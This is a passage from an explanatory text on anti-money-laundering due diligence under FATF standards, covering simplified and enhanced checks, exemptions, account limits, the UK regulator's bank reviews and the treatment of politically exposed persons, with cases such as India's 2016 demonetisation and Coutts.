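Under the FATF standards, no single factor determines the level of checks. Being a non-resident is an example of *potentially* higher risk, which the bank must weigh against everything else it knows, so the Norwegian couple with the holiday flat should receive standard due diligence. This is the correct reading of the text, but banks may not always work this way in practice, because weighing every case takes trained staff and time, whereas a rule that sends all non-residents to enhanced due diligence is easy to write and to show to a supervisor.

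The 2025 amendments address part of this problem. FATF noted that about 1.4 billion people had no bank account, and it now requires supervisors to take account of the measures a firm has taken to reduce its risks. This is meant to stop firms from carrying out excessive checks because a supervisor considered the risks but not those measures. FATF's *Guidance on Financial Inclusion and Anti-Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Measures* later advised countries and firms on proportionate checks that would bring more people into the formal financial system.

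Proxies such as a foreign address are easiest to defend when an account opens, because the bank has not yet seen any transactions. They become harder to defend as evidence accumulates. For example, a nurse might live just across the border and have her wages from a local hospital paid into her account. After two years of wages, groceries and a car loan, the bank knows far more about her than it could infer from her address, and it would struggle to explain why she should still get enhanced due diligence.

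## Simplified due diligence and how low-risk exemptions were exploited

Simplified due diligence keeps all four measures in reduced form, whereas an exemption drops one or more of them. People often confuse the two, and some laws have called both "simplified due diligence". The difference matters most after a crime, because even light checks put a customer's name in the bank's file, which may hold nothing on an exempt customer.

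### The grounds for an exemption

The FATF uses "lower" risk when referring to simplified measures and "low" risk when referring to exemptions. The distinction matters because an account can be less risky than average but still too risky to leave unchecked.

Only a country can grant an exemption, and paragraph 8 of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 1 gives it two grounds. The first applies when the country has assessed the risk of a particular type of institution or activity as low, and the exemption covers only limited and justified circumstances. The second applies when a person or company carries out a financial activity so rarely, or on so small a scale, that the risk is low. A hotel that changes a little foreign cash for its guests might qualify under the second ground, but a business that transfers money could not, however few transfers it makes. CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation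 1* (2025), an explainer from the FATF's regional body for the Caribbean, adds that the country must show that the risk is low because the activity is limited, so the hotel's good reputation would not be enough.

Until February 2025, the Note allowed exemptions only where there was a "proven" low risk and in "strictly" limited circumstances. The FATF then changed "proven" to "assessed" and deleted "strictly". The old test was close to impossible to meet, since a country that knows of no laundering through school savings accounts may never have looked for any. The new test is closer to what a government can find out, but a careless assessment will also satisfy it more easily. The CFATF stresses that countries must still justify each exemption with an appropriate risk assessment.

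### The four example measures

Paragraph 21 of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 gives four examples of simplified measures. In the first, the bank verifies identity after the relationship has begun, for instance once transactions pass a set amount. The FATF also allows delayed verification in securities trading, but a broker must finish it as soon as reasonably practicable. A customer with a simplified account who stays below the set amount may never have to show a document.

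A bank may also update its information on the customer less often. For example, it might ask a pensioner to confirm her address every ten years and an importer every two. This saves a lot across a million accounts, but some of the addresses will be wrong.

The third example is less intensive monitoring, based on a reasonable monetary threshold. If a bank examines only payments above EUR 1,000 on a group of savings accounts, its staff can spend their time elsewhere. This suits accounts whose main risk is large-scale laundering, but it can miss terrorist financing, because the payments involved may all be below the threshold.

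Finally, the bank may infer the purpose of the relationship from the type of account or transaction instead of asking the customer. The purpose is clear, for example, when an account accepts only wages or a savings plan is for school fees.

These are illustrations, and a country may allow others. Whatever the bank chooses to reduce should match the reason for the lower risk.

A bank may not use simplified measures when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or when a specific higher-risk scenario applies. This prohibition is absolute, but a bank that barely monitors its customers will rarely notice anything suspicious, so the prohibition will rarely take effect. A bank that relaxes its initial checks therefore has good reason to keep monitoring customers afterwards.

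### "Allow and encourage"

The duty to "allow and encourage" simplified measures was new in 2025. FATF (2025) traces it to FATF's 2021 review of the unintended effects of its standards. The review found that countries that misapply the risk-based approach can cause financial exclusion, undue targeting of non-profit organisations, curbs on human rights, and de-risking, in which banks drop whole classes of customer instead of managing their risk.

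The FATF puts the number of people without a bank account at about 1.4 billion, but this figure doesn't show how many are excluded because of due diligence. In the World Bank's 2021 survey, adults without an account most often cited lack of money, while roughly a quarter cited missing documents. That is still about 350 million people, and simplified checks can help many of them directly.

The FATF also has its own reason to want these people to have bank accounts. CFATF explains that people without accounts turn to cash and unregulated services, where no firm monitors payments or reports suspicions, and that criminals can trick or force them into moving illicit money. The first point is stronger than the second, because a new account creates records that cash would not, but criminals may also want to use that account.

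The revision replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout the Recommendations. The change in meaning is small, and the FATF made the change partly to match the vocabulary used in financial inclusion work. According to the FATF, a proportionate measure appropriately corresponds to the level of risk and effectively mitigates it. A bank that asks a farm worker for three years of tax returns doesn't meet this definition, because it asks for more than the risk warrants. Nor does a bank that lets anyone open fifty unnamed accounts, because it leaves the risk unmitigated.

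"Encourage" is the vaguer part of the new duty. CFATF notes that countries need not copy the word into their laws, and can comply by issuing guidance on when simplified measures are appropriate or by promoting them in meetings with firms. Countries should also identify areas of lower risk, for example in their national risk assessments. A bank can then cite these findings if a supervisor later questions its lighter checks. The findings do not oblige the bank to open an account for anyone, and a bank that earns little from small accounts may still decline to open them.

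Countries can also simplify requirements other than customer checks, for example by inspecting lower-risk firms less often or making it easier for them to register or obtain a licence. These measures lower a small provider's costs without reducing what it knows about its customers, so they carry a different kind of risk from lighter due diligence.

In June 2025 the FATF followed the revision with guidance on financial inclusion. The FATF revised its assessment methodology on the same day, so that assessors would judge countries against the new wording in future evaluations. The guidance also widened the FATF's definition of financial inclusion. CGAP reports that the earlier definition covered only access to financial services, and that critics thought this undermined the FATF's own aims, particularly where accounts were dormant or little used. The criticism is fair, because a government can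 meet an access target by opening millions of accounts that nobody uses, and a bank has no pattern of normal behaviour in a dormant account against which to compare an unusual payment.

In one of the guidance's examples, Singapore's monetary authority works with retail banks to offer Limited Purpose Banking Accounts to higher-risk customers, such as people with a history of serious financial crime. The accounts cover basic banking needs and are subject to enhanced monitoring. The banks must also document their risk assessments and provide a clear review process when they reject a customer or close an account. A restricted product can therefore come with stricter checks. The limits reduce the harm a customer could do, and the bank decides separately how closely to monitor the customer.

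### India's small accounts

Many countries combine low limits with simplified due diligence in a tiered scheme, in which the customer can do more with the account after passing fuller checks. India's rules have included such a scheme since 2010. A person without the usual identity documents can open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint, which she provides in front of a bank officer. The account has three limits:

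| What the rule limits | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Balance at any time | INR 50,000 |
| Withdrawals and transfers in a month | INR 10,000 |
| Total credits in a financial year | INR 100,000 |

In late 2016 the balance limit was worth roughly USD 700. Government welfare payments may take the balance above the limit, but the account cannot receive money from abroad until the holder has fully proved her identity. The account lasts for twelve months, and for another twelve if she shows that she has applied for an official document. If the bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, it must establish her identity at once.

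Under simplified due diligence, all four standard measures still apply in reduced form. The bank identifies the customer but postpones full verification, can infer the purpose from the type of account, and can leave much of the routine monitoring to software that blocks any payment above a limit. A customer who needs more than the account allows has a practical reason to obtain documents and move to an ordinary account.

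By November 2016, Indian banks had opened about 250 million basic accounts under Jan Dhan, a national financial inclusion programme begun in 2014. Some were small accounts and others had full identity checks. On 8 November the government announced that INR 500 and INR 1,000 notes would cease to be legal tender and gave people until the end of December to deposit them. Anyone with a large hoard of undeclared cash now had to explain it or find other people to deposit it.

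Total Jan Dhan balances rose from about INR 456 billion on 9 November to about INR 740 billion in early December. The finance ministry warned that some people were paying account holders to deposit other people's cash. On 29 November the Reserve Bank of India restricted withdrawals from the accounts, generally to INR 10,000 a month for holders with full identity checks and INR 5,000 for the rest. The bank said it wanted to protect farmers and other rural account holders from money launderers.

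Much of the increase must have been legitimate, since every household with old notes had to deposit them somewhere. The rise also averaged only about INR 1,100 per account, far below the INR 50,000 limit. But the limit gave little protection, because a hoarder could split INR 5 million among a hundred willing account holders, and each account, taken alone, could look like it held a family's savings.

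### Europe's automatic exemptions

The European Union had a different problem, because its law specified in advance which customers were low-risk. Under its 2005 anti-money-laundering directive, firms did not have to apply most of the usual measures to certain classes of customer and product, including other financial institutions, listed companies, domestic public authorities, low-premium life insurance and some electronic money. The directive called this simplified due diligence, but under the FATF's distinction it was largely a set of exemptions, because a firm only had to gather enough information to show that the customer fell into one of the classes.

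Such a list takes little effort to apply and treats similar customers alike. But a launderer can also learn from it exactly what kind of customer to resemble, and once a bank has confirmed that a customer is on the list, it has little reason to look further. When the European Commission proposed a new directive in 2013, it described the old provisions as too permissive because they exempted whole categories outright.

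The directive that followed in May 2015 ended the automatic treatment. It kept most of the old classes, but only as factors that may suggest lower risk. A firm must satisfy itself that the particular relationship or transaction is lower risk before simplifying due diligence, and must monitor enough to detect unusual or suspicious transactions. The technical standards of 2026 add detail to this approach. The approach takes more work because a firm has to assess each kind of customer, and two firms may reach different conclusions.

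### Prepaid cards and the Paris attacks

The 2015 directive kept a true exemption for electronic money. Countries could let firms sell low-value prepaid cards without identifying the buyer if the cards could be used only to buy goods and services and could not be loaded with anonymous electronic money, and if the issuer monitored their use. The exemption existed because few people would show identification to buy a gift card.

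On 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. French officials said later that month that the attackers had used prepaid cards to pay for some of their preparations. Member states had not yet put the directive into national law, so the older EU rules still applied. Those rules let firms issue prepaid cards without checking the customer if the cards held no more than EUR 250, or if they were reloadable and handled no more than EUR 2,500 a year.

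The Commission proposed stricter limits in July 2016, and the EU adopted them in 2018, with January 2020 as the deadline for national laws.

| Condition for a card without identity checks | 2015 directive | 2018 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the card may hold | EUR 250, or up to EUR 500 for domestic cards if the country chose | EUR 150 |
| Most that a reloadable card may pay out in a month | EUR 250 | EUR 150 |
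| Largest cash withdrawal or redemption | EUR 100 | EUR 50 |
| Largest single online payment | No separate limit | EUR 50 |

It is hard to say how much these limits would have hindered the attackers. An early French official estimate put the cost of the attacks at no more than EUR 30,000, and the Centre for the Analysis of Terrorism, a French research group, later estimated about EUR 82,000. Low-value cards could conveniently have covered only part of this. One member of the group hired cars in his own name, so an identity check on a card would not by itself have exposed the plot. But it would have given investigators a record linking a payment to a person, which would have been useful after the attacks and possibly before them.

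The cut from EUR 250 to EUR 150 also has less effect than it appears to, because people can buy more cards. Someone with EUR 3,000 to spend needs twenty cards at the new limit instead of twelve at the old one. The limit on online payments probably matters more, because extra cards do not help someone making a single EUR 400 purchase from a seller who will not split the payment.

### Why a limit per account fails

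If the law limits each account to an amount *L*, a person who controls *n* accounts can hold *n* × *L*. Unless something also restricts *n*, the limit determines only how many accounts the person needs to hold a given sum.

Binance, a virtual-asset exchange, is the clearest example. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay more than USD 4 billion. For several years it had let customers open a basic account with only an email address and a password. Customers could withdraw no more than two bitcoin a day from each account, but according to the facts in the US case, they could open more accounts by using a new email address for each. Because Binance set the limit in bitcoin, its dollar value also rose, from about USD 5,000 when the exchange opened in mid-2017 to more than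 USD 100,000 in the spring of 2021.

Binance had not obtained a lawful exemption, so its conduct is poor evidence against well-designed simplified accounts. It does show that a limit achieves little when users can create new identities for free, and free accounts for AI services have the same weakness.

Setting the limit for each person would remedy this only if banks could tell which accounts belonged to the same person. India's central bank tried it in 2005 with an earlier kind of simplified account, for customers who expected to keep no more than INR 50,000 across all their accounts. The scheme was meant to serve people who could not easily prove who they were, and without a shared identifier, banks had to rely largely on what customers told them.

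Nigeria has moved towards such an identifier. In December 2023 its central bank required even the lowest tier of accounts to have a national identity number or a Bank Verification Number, which links a person's accounts at different banks to one set of biometric data. This makes duplicate accounts much easier to find, but it also brings back part of the exclusion problem, because people with neither number must get one before they can use the simplest account. The trade-off seems worthwhile where enrolment is free and close to home, but many of the people the scheme was meant to reach will keep using cash if enrolling takes a day's journey.

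An identifier would not have stopped the deposits in India, where the hoarder could use a hundred real people with one account each. A bank can detect that arrangement only by comparing accounts. It might notice that a hundred customers, none of whom had ever deposited more than INR 2,000, each deposited INR 50,000 in the same week and later paid the same man. If the bank has simplified its monitoring, as it is allowed to, by examining only payments above INR 50,000, it will miss all of them. Delaying identity verification does less damage here, since all hundred customers would have passed.

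## What enhanced due diligence requires

Under enhanced due diligence, a bank adds checks to the four standard measures. Paragraph 20 of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 lists these checks, but the only one it requires for every higher-risk customer is closer monitoring of the relationship. The others are examples, although Recommendation 12 requires several of them for certain politically exposed persons. The FATF does not specify what counts as proof, so the third column below lists documents a bank might accept.

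| Measure | What the bank asks for | What might count as proof | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information on the customer | Occupation, total assets, business interests, and more frequent updates of identity data | Company registers, court records, press reports | The customer has left something important off the application form |
| More information on the purpose | Why the customer wants this account at this bank, and what payments to expect | Accounts, contracts with suppliers | The customer plans to use the account for something else |
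| Source of funds or source of wealth | Where this money comes from, or how the customer became rich | Sale contracts, tax returns, inheritance papers | The money is the proceeds of crime |
| Reasons for transactions | Why the customer is making a particular payment | Invoices, loan agreements, shipping documents | The payment is for goods or services that don't exist |
| Senior management approval | A senior manager's decision to start or continue the relationship | A signed decision with reasons | Sales staff accept a profitable customer despite the risk |
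| Closer monitoring | Explanations of payments that do not fit the customer's profile | Evidence that supports the explanation | The customer's activity changes after the account opens |
| First payment from another bank | A transfer from the customer's own account at a bank with similar due diligence standards | Payment data that name the customer as sender | The customer is using a false identity or someone else's money |

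A bank should choose the enhanced measures that suit the risk it has found. If the coffee company deposits EUR 60,000 a month in cash from its market stalls, till records would help the bank judge whether the money comes from coffee sales. A first payment from another bank would give it almost no information about the cash. If Clara holds her shares for her brother, the bank needs to know more about him and what else the family owns.

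*Banks' management of high money-laundering risk situations* (2011) gives detailed evidence of how banks apply these measures. For this report, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, made 35 visits to 27 banking groups, where it interviewed staff and read a sample of files on high-risk customers. It chose the banks because their products or customers exposed them to high risk, not because of known faults in their controls.

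### Checking the customer's own account

Additional information is most useful when it comes from someone other than the customer. A man who describes himself as a property developer will probably not mention that a newspaper has accused him of bribing planning officials, but an internet search may reveal this. Most of the major banks that the FSA visited also commissioned intelligence reports on customers who worried them. The UK branch of one foreign bank charged each report to the business unit of the relationship manager, the employee who looks after the client and often brings in the business, and the managers often decided not to order one.

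A bank that finds a corruption allegation against a customer needs to find out how specific it is, who made it and whether it concerns the money the customer wants to deposit, and then record why it accepted or refused the customer. It does not need to establish guilt. More than a quarter of the banks treated the absence of a criminal conviction as reason enough not to act on corruption allegations, even when reputable sources had repeated them for years. This caution has some merit, because political rivals do invent accusations and a bank cannot hold a trial. But a missing conviction is weak evidence of innocence when the customer is on good terms with the government that would have to prosecute him.

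Questions about purpose and particular transactions work in a similar way, as do the questions some AI companies ask about intended use before granting wider access. Suppose the coffee company wants to pay EUR 400,000 to a consultant abroad and produces an invoice for "advisory services". The invoice alone doesn't prove that the consultant did any work. The bank could ask for the contract and some evidence of the work, such as a report, and check that the consultant's business exists. According to the FSA, staff at nearly a quarter of the banks asked the customer or the relationship manager to explain an unusual transaction but sought no independent evidence for the answer, even where the customer faced serious allegations of crime.

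### Source of funds and source of wealth

Source of funds means where the money in this relationship comes from, while source of wealth means how the person acquired everything they own. A bank can establish either one and still know almost nothing about the other.

For example, Erik is an engineer who has earned EUR 80,000 a year for 20 years and now deposits EUR 2 million. His gross salary over that time totals EUR 1.6 million, so he could not have saved the deposit from it even if he had paid no tax and spent nothing. If he had saved 30% of his gross salary, he would have EUR 480,000, or roughly EUR 790,000 if he had invested it at 5% a year.

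Erik explains that he has sold a house and shows the bank the contract. The land registry confirms the sale, and the EUR 2 million arrived from the buyer's lawyer. The bank now knows the source of funds.

But the registry also shows that Erik bought the house ten years ago for EUR 1.3 million, without a mortgage. By then he had earned a total of EUR 800,000 before tax, so at least EUR 500,000 of the price must have come from somewhere other than his salary. If he had saved 30% of his pay and left it uninvested, the unexplained amount would be EUR 1.06 million. He also lists shares and a holiday home worth EUR 3 million on his application form.

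| Part of Erik's EUR 5 million | Amount | What the sale contract explains |
|---|---|---|
| What he paid for the house | EUR 1.3 million | Nothing about where he got the money |
| The rise in the house's value | EUR 0.7 million | The gain, provided he bought the house with honest money |
| Shares and holiday home | EUR 3 million | Nothing |

The condition in the second row matters because a house bought with bribes is still the proceeds of corruption after its price rises. The FSA found banks that apparently treated allegedly corrupt gains as legitimate once the customer had invested them in respectable ventures.

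The gap in Erik's finances gives the bank a reason to ask questions, but it may have an innocent explanation. If inheritance papers show that his mother left him EUR 4 million eleven years ago, he could have put EUR 1.06 million into the house and had EUR 2.94 million left, which is close to the value of his other assets. That would plausibly explain his whole fortune, and the bank could verify the will and the size of the estate without tracing every share he has bought since.

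The FATF's example refers to source of funds *or* source of wealth, so a bank could read it as allowing the sale contract alone. That may be enough for a customer whose only unusual feature is one large deposit, but it is not enough for Erik, because the contract shows the source of the funds and leaves most of his fortune unexplained. The corresponding list in the EU (2024) anti-money-laundering regulation joins the two with "and".

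AMLA's consultation draft *Additional information on the source of funds, and source of wealth* (February 2026) is more specific about evidence and lists tax declarations, recent pay slips, audited accounts, property deeds, loan agreements, inheritance papers and sale contracts. Firms may also use public registers, reputable media and other independent, reliable sources. One kind of document may be enough if it satisfies the firm that the money is lawful. This flexibility helps people whose wealth comes from a farm or a family business and who have never had a pay slip. It could also let a careless bank accept Erik's sale contract without checking further. AMLA received 325 responses and published its revised text on 30 September 2026 in the final report on its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624*, which it will submit to the European Commission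 for adoption.

Three quarters of the banks that the FSA visited failed to obtain adequate information on source of wealth and source of funds. Their forms contained blanks or answers such as "from business" and "money left over from shopping trips to the UK". A quarter stopped asking as soon as they met any difficulty, for instance when a customer said his English was too poor to explain where his wealth came from. When banks did obtain relevant information, nearly three quarters of them did nothing to verify it. In one case, London staff asked a colleague abroad about corruption allegations surrounding a customer's wealth. He replied that he didn't know where the funds came from, but that "they are definitely hers". The London office accepted this, although the assurance was about who owned the funds, not where they came from.

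Honest customers can also struggle to meet the standard. Someone who sold a shop in 1994 may have no contract, and a refugee may come from a country where the registry has burned down. A sensible bank will concentrate on the largest and most recent parts of the customer's wealth and accept weaker evidence for the rest. It should then record which parts it could not verify, so that whoever approves the customer knows.

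### What senior approval adds

Senior management approval changes who takes the decision, and is the only measure in the list that produces no new information about the customer. Many of the banks rewarded relationship managers mainly for profit and new business, and at more than a quarter of the banks these managers appeared too close to their customers to judge them objectively. A senior manager outside the sales team has less to gain from any one account. That manager also signs off on the decision, and in the UK certain senior managers can face criminal liability if their neglect leads to an offence by the bank.

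Whether this works depends on what the senior manager is told. One major bank did thorough enhanced due diligence on a former government minister who had grown rich from business assets that a senior military officer had awarded him. The officer faced serious and credible corruption allegations, but the approval committee received a four-page paper on the former minister that did not mention the officer. At a fifth of the banks, relationship managers left out or played down allegations in their briefings, sometimes on the grounds that the customer was "very nice" or came from a respectable family.

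A relationship manager can also avoid the approval by rating the customer as low risk. At the private wealth arm of another major bank, the FSA read many files on politically exposed persons and found that staff had ticked "low" on almost all of them, including some that contained serious corruption allegations.

In other cases, the right person had the relevant facts but judged them by the wrong standard. A member of one bank's anti-money-laundering team signed off very high-risk customers "provided there is sufficient business to justify the risk". That standard is reasonable for a loan, where the bank bears the loss if it is wrong, but much of the harm from laundered money falls on the victims of the original crime. At a quarter of the banks, senior management seemed more worried that a customer might cause a public scandal than that he might be a criminal.

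Too many cases can turn senior management approval into a formality, even when everyone is honest. A director who sets aside two hours a week for approvals can give four customers half an hour each, or forty customers three minutes each. In three minutes she can check little more than whether the form is complete. Banks that send every non-resident to enhanced due diligence therefore leave senior managers less time for the few customers who most need their attention.

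One remedy is for compliance staff, who do not depend on the sale, to write or check the briefing. Another is for the approver to record which concerns she considered and why she accepted them. More than a third of the banks had approval records too vague to show this. The best example in the FSA's review is a major international bank that required its business areas to justify keeping each politically exposed client every year, based on the legitimacy of the client's wealth and funds. The chief executive and senior compliance staff then reviewed every case in detail. This reverses the usual pressure to keep clients, because a client stays only if someone can justify it.

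### Closer monitoring and the first payment

For the compulsory measure, the FATF suggests that banks increase the number and timing of their controls and select transaction patterns for further examination. A bank might, for example, lower the amount at which its software raises an alert, or review the customer's file more often. The most common schedule among banks in the FSA's sample was to review high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every two years and low-risk customers every three.

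A small foreign bank opened a savings account for a restaurateur and recorded an expected annual income of GBP 20,000 to 30,000. Within three months he deposited GBP 150,000, and more than GBP 3 million followed over the next three years. Even at the top of the range, he would have earned about GBP 90,000 in that time. The bank had his expected income on file, but nobody treated the deposits as unusual or asked him about them.

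An annual review can be as perfunctory as an approval. The FSA found that compliance staff had signed reviews that were exact copies of the previous year's. One review of a high-risk customer consisted only of the words "unable to get new info". At nearly half the banks, the FSA found no evidence that staff had reviewed any high-risk files, though many of those banks' policies required it.

The first-payment measure is much simpler to carry out. The bank does not activate the account until money arrives from an account in the customer's name at another bank with similar due diligence standards. This is useful when the customer is remote, because an impostor with a stolen passport would also need control of an account in the victim's name. The payment also gives investigators a trail back to the other bank.

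However, the payment shows only that another bank once accepted the customer. That bank may have checked him badly, or applied simplified due diligence because he kept only EUR 500 in the account at the time. Some banks in the FSA's sample made a similar mistake with investment visas, which the UK granted to people who held enough money in regulated institutions. The banks disregarded allegations against customers because they held the visa, although the visa was not evidence of the holder's integrity. Someone who has no bank account yet also can't make such a payment, so a bank that insists on it will exclude the people whom the 2025 amendments were meant to bring in.

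### Later reviews of the files

The FSA's percentages are based on 27 banking groups, so each group accounts for almost four percentage points. The regulator deliberately chose banks with risky business, so the three-quarters figure is not an estimate for all British banks. It is also a share of banks, and does not show what proportion of files were deficient. Still, the failures were too widespread to blame on a few banks, since they involved most of the major ones. The FSA also noted that several of the weaknesses resembled those it had reported in 2001, when it examined how UK banks had handled accounts linked to the former Nigerian ruler Sani Abacha.

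The review also led to penalties. The FSA had visited the private bank Coutts in October 2010 and found serious and systemic failings in its controls on high-risk customers. It fined the bank GBP 8.75 million, as the law firm RPC reported in *FSA delivers on AML promise* (2012).

A later case suggests that source of wealth remained harder to verify than source of funds. Finance Magnates' *Two-Thirds of FCA's AML Fines Trace Back to Outdated Customer Records* reports that, in a sample of 50 files, Al Rayan Bank had failed to verify source of funds for 82% of customers and source of wealth for 96%. These figures come from one bank with serious problems, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

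In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, carried out the closest recent counterpart to the 2011 review. It read customer files and policies and interviewed staff at firms in five sectors, including wholesale banking, asset management and crowdfunding. Most firms adjusted their checks to the customer's risk, and the stronger ones documented each stage of enhanced due diligence. Others had no evidence to show that they had taken any enhanced measures, or had files in which they appeared to treat low-risk and high-risk customers much the same. Some policies did not specify which customers needed senior approval. At one firm, the staff who took on customers also checked that work, although the check was meant to be independent.

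The FCA gave no percentages for these faults, so its review cannot show whether practice has improved since 2011. The FCA's *Asset management and alternative firms’ financial crime controls* (2026) reports that 10% of a sample of 242 firms did not verify high-risk customers' source of wealth. This cannot be compared directly with the nearly three quarters of banks that failed to verify such information in 2011. The 2026 figure comes from a different industry and rests on a questionnaire, with interviews at a smaller group of firms, whereas the FSA examined the banks' files. Many of those banks would presumably have answered that they verified source of wealth, since their forms had a box for it.

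## Politically exposed persons and listed countries

A bank can avoid most enhanced measures by rating a customer as low risk, and the FSA found staff who had done this for almost every politically exposed person (PEP) among their customers. The FATF standard requires enhanced due diligence for two groups, whatever their risk rating. Recommendation 12 covers people who hold or have held high public office in another country, and Recommendation 19 covers customers from the few countries for which the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence.

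### Who counts as a PEP

The FATF defines a politically exposed person as someone who holds or has held a prominent public function. Its examples include heads of state, senior politicians, senior judges and military officers, executives of state-owned companies, important party officials, and the directors and board members of international organisations. The definition excludes middle-ranking and junior officials but sets no exact cut-off. According to FATF's *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013), the importance of a post depends on the size of the country, how its government works and the powers of the post. For example, the mayor of a capital city may control a larger budget than a minister on a small island.

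Whether a PEP is foreign or domestic depends on which country gave her the office, not on her nationality or home address. A Ghanaian minister with a flat in London is a foreign PEP to a British bank and a domestic PEP to a Ghanaian one.

Recommendation 12 gives the bank four duties:

1. Have a risk-management system that can determine whether a customer or beneficial owner is a PEP.
2. Obtain senior management approval before starting the relationship, or before continuing it if an existing customer becomes a PEP.
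3. Take reasonable measures to establish both the source of wealth and the source of funds.
4. Monitor the relationship more closely than usual.

The third duty covers both source of funds and source of wealth. If Erik had been a foreign minister instead of an engineer, his bank would have had to look into the source of his wealth as well as the sale contract for his house.

Recommendation 12 applies its four duties automatically only to foreign PEPs, although people often summarise it as requiring enhanced due diligence for every PEP. For domestic PEPs and those of international organisations, the bank must take reasonable measures to find out whether the customer is one, mostly by reviewing information it already holds, and then assess the risk of the relationship. It must carry out the other three duties only if that risk is higher. A bank that reasonably rates its own country's transport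 minister as a normal risk can apply standard due diligence to her.

FATF's first mandatory PEP rules, in 2003, covered only foreign PEPs. It added domestic and international organisation PEPs in 2012, partly to match the United Nations Convention against Corruption, but kept the stricter treatment for foreign ones. One reason is that a bank may know little about what a foreign official earns, so it will struggle to recognise a deposit that is too large. Corrupt officials also tend to hide their money abroad. However, FATF warns countries not to assume that domestic PEPs always carry less risk. In a country with serious corruption, a domestic minister may pose a greater risk to a bank than a Danish minister would.

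Banks may buy commercial databases of PEPs, but the FATF neither requires them nor considers them sufficient. Identifying PEPs may not be the hardest part. In many of the corruption cases behind the guidance, the bank knew within about a year that its customer was a PEP but still didn't apply the right measures.

### Relatives, associates and former office-holders

The measures also cover family members and close associates, because a corrupt official can easily put money in his wife's name. The FATF does not define either group. Close family may mean parents, siblings, spouse and children in one country, but include cousins or a whole clan in another. Close associates can include business partners, unmarried partners and prominent members of the same party. In one FATF example, a bank should treat a foreign PEP's infant son as a foreign PEP for as long as it treats his parent as one, so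 opening a savings account for him would need a senior manager's approval.

Suppose the brother for whom Clara secretly holds 30% of the coffee company is a deputy minister abroad. He is a beneficial owner, so the bank must apply Recommendation 12 to the company's account. Anna, Boris and David might also count as his close associates, since the FATF's examples include people who share the ownership of a company with a PEP. The UK regulator, the FCA, takes a narrower view in *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025). It advises firms not to treat the other owners as associates automatically, and not to treat a company as a PEP unless the PEP exercises significant control over it. The advice on other owners is sensible, because David may never have heard of the brother. The advice on companies fits less well with Recommendation 12, which makes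 no exception for foreign PEPs who own a large share of a business but don't run it.

Banks can still treat customers as politically exposed persons (PEPs) after they leave office. The FATF sets no time limit and wants banks to judge former PEPs by the remaining risk, based on factors such as how senior they were, how much informal influence they still have, and whether their new job is connected to the old one. A president who chose his successor may still be able to direct contracts to his friends, while a defeated opposition member of parliament probably has no such power. This approach ties the extra questions to the risk, but customers can't know when the questions will end.

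### The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom

| | Domestic PEPs | Foreign PEPs | After leaving office |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | Enhanced measures if the relationship is higher risk | Enhanced measures always | No fixed period; depends on risk |
| European Union | Enhanced measures always | Enhanced measures always | At least 12 months, then until the risk has passed |
| United States | No specific rule | Enhanced scrutiny of private banking accounts | Former officials remain covered, with no fixed end |
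| United Kingdom | Enhanced measures always, but less extensive unless other risk factors are present | Enhanced measures always, with their extent depending on risk | At least 12 months, and longer if the person poses a higher risk |

The EU has gone furthest. Its 2005 directive required enhanced measures only for PEPs who lived in another country, but the 2015 directive extended them to all PEPs. The 2024 regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, will expand the definition of a PEP to include the heads of regional and local authorities with at least 50,000 inhabitants, and will extend the measures to the siblings of people in the highest offices.

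American law uses the term "senior foreign political figure" and has no equivalent category for domestic officials. Its special rule for these figures covers only private banking accounts, which are defined as requiring a deposit of at least USD 1 million and having a bank employee who looks after the client. The rule is much narrower than Recommendation 12, which has no minimum deposit. For example, the rule does not cover a foreign minister with USD 40,000 in an ordinary American current account, although the bank must still consider her risk under its general due diligence rules.

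Since 10 January 2024, British law has required firms to start from the presumption that a domestic PEP, or a relative or close associate of one, presents a lower risk than a foreign PEP. If a firm finds no enhanced risk factors, it must apply less extensive measures than it would to a foreign PEP. It must still apply some enhanced due diligence, which is more than the FATF requires for a domestic PEP of ordinary risk.

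FATF's guidance is that foreign PEPs are always high risk, but Britain's FCA lets firms apply lighter enhanced measures to those from countries with anti-corruption systems of similar transparency to Britain's. A Norwegian minister may therefore face fewer questions in London than FATF suggests. The guidance isn't binding, but the four duties in Recommendation 12 are part of the standard, so a British bank can lighten the checks but can't skip any.

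These differences cause trouble for banks that operate in several countries. A British group must apply the lower-risk presumption for UK PEPs in its foreign branches too, unless local law forbids it. But the authorities in the branch's country may regard a British member of parliament as a foreign PEP who needs full enhanced due diligence. Several firms raised this conflict with the FCA, which replied that it could not advise them on other countries' laws.

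### Farage and Coutts

The treatment of domestic PEPs became front-page news in Britain in summer 2023. On 29 June Nigel Farage, the former leader of the UK Independence Party, announced that his bank was closing his accounts and suggested that his PEP status might be one reason. The bank was Coutts, which NatWest owns.

The BBC reported that Farage no longer met Coutts's wealth requirement. He then used his right to see his personal data to obtain the papers of the committee that had discussed him. The papers covered the commercial value of his account, but also described his public statements as at odds with the bank's position as an inclusive organisation. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had talked to a BBC journalist about his relationship with the bank. Travers Smith, the law firm that NatWest hired to investigate, concluded that the bank had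 closed the account lawfully and mainly for commercial reasons, because the account was losing money, but criticised how the bank had handled the closure. NatWest settled with Farage in March 2025 and apologised to him.

The case is weak evidence that PEP rules drive people out of banks, though it is often cited as an example. Coutts's reasons concerned profit and reputation, and neither Recommendation 12 nor British law requires a bank to drop customers because of their opinions. Farage had also left the European Parliament in January 2020, so the twelve months for which PEP measures remained compulsory after that office had ended long before the closure. The case does show how hard it is for a customer to find out whether his PEP status affected a bank's decision, since Farage learned Coutts's reasons only from its internal papers.

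### What the UK regulator found

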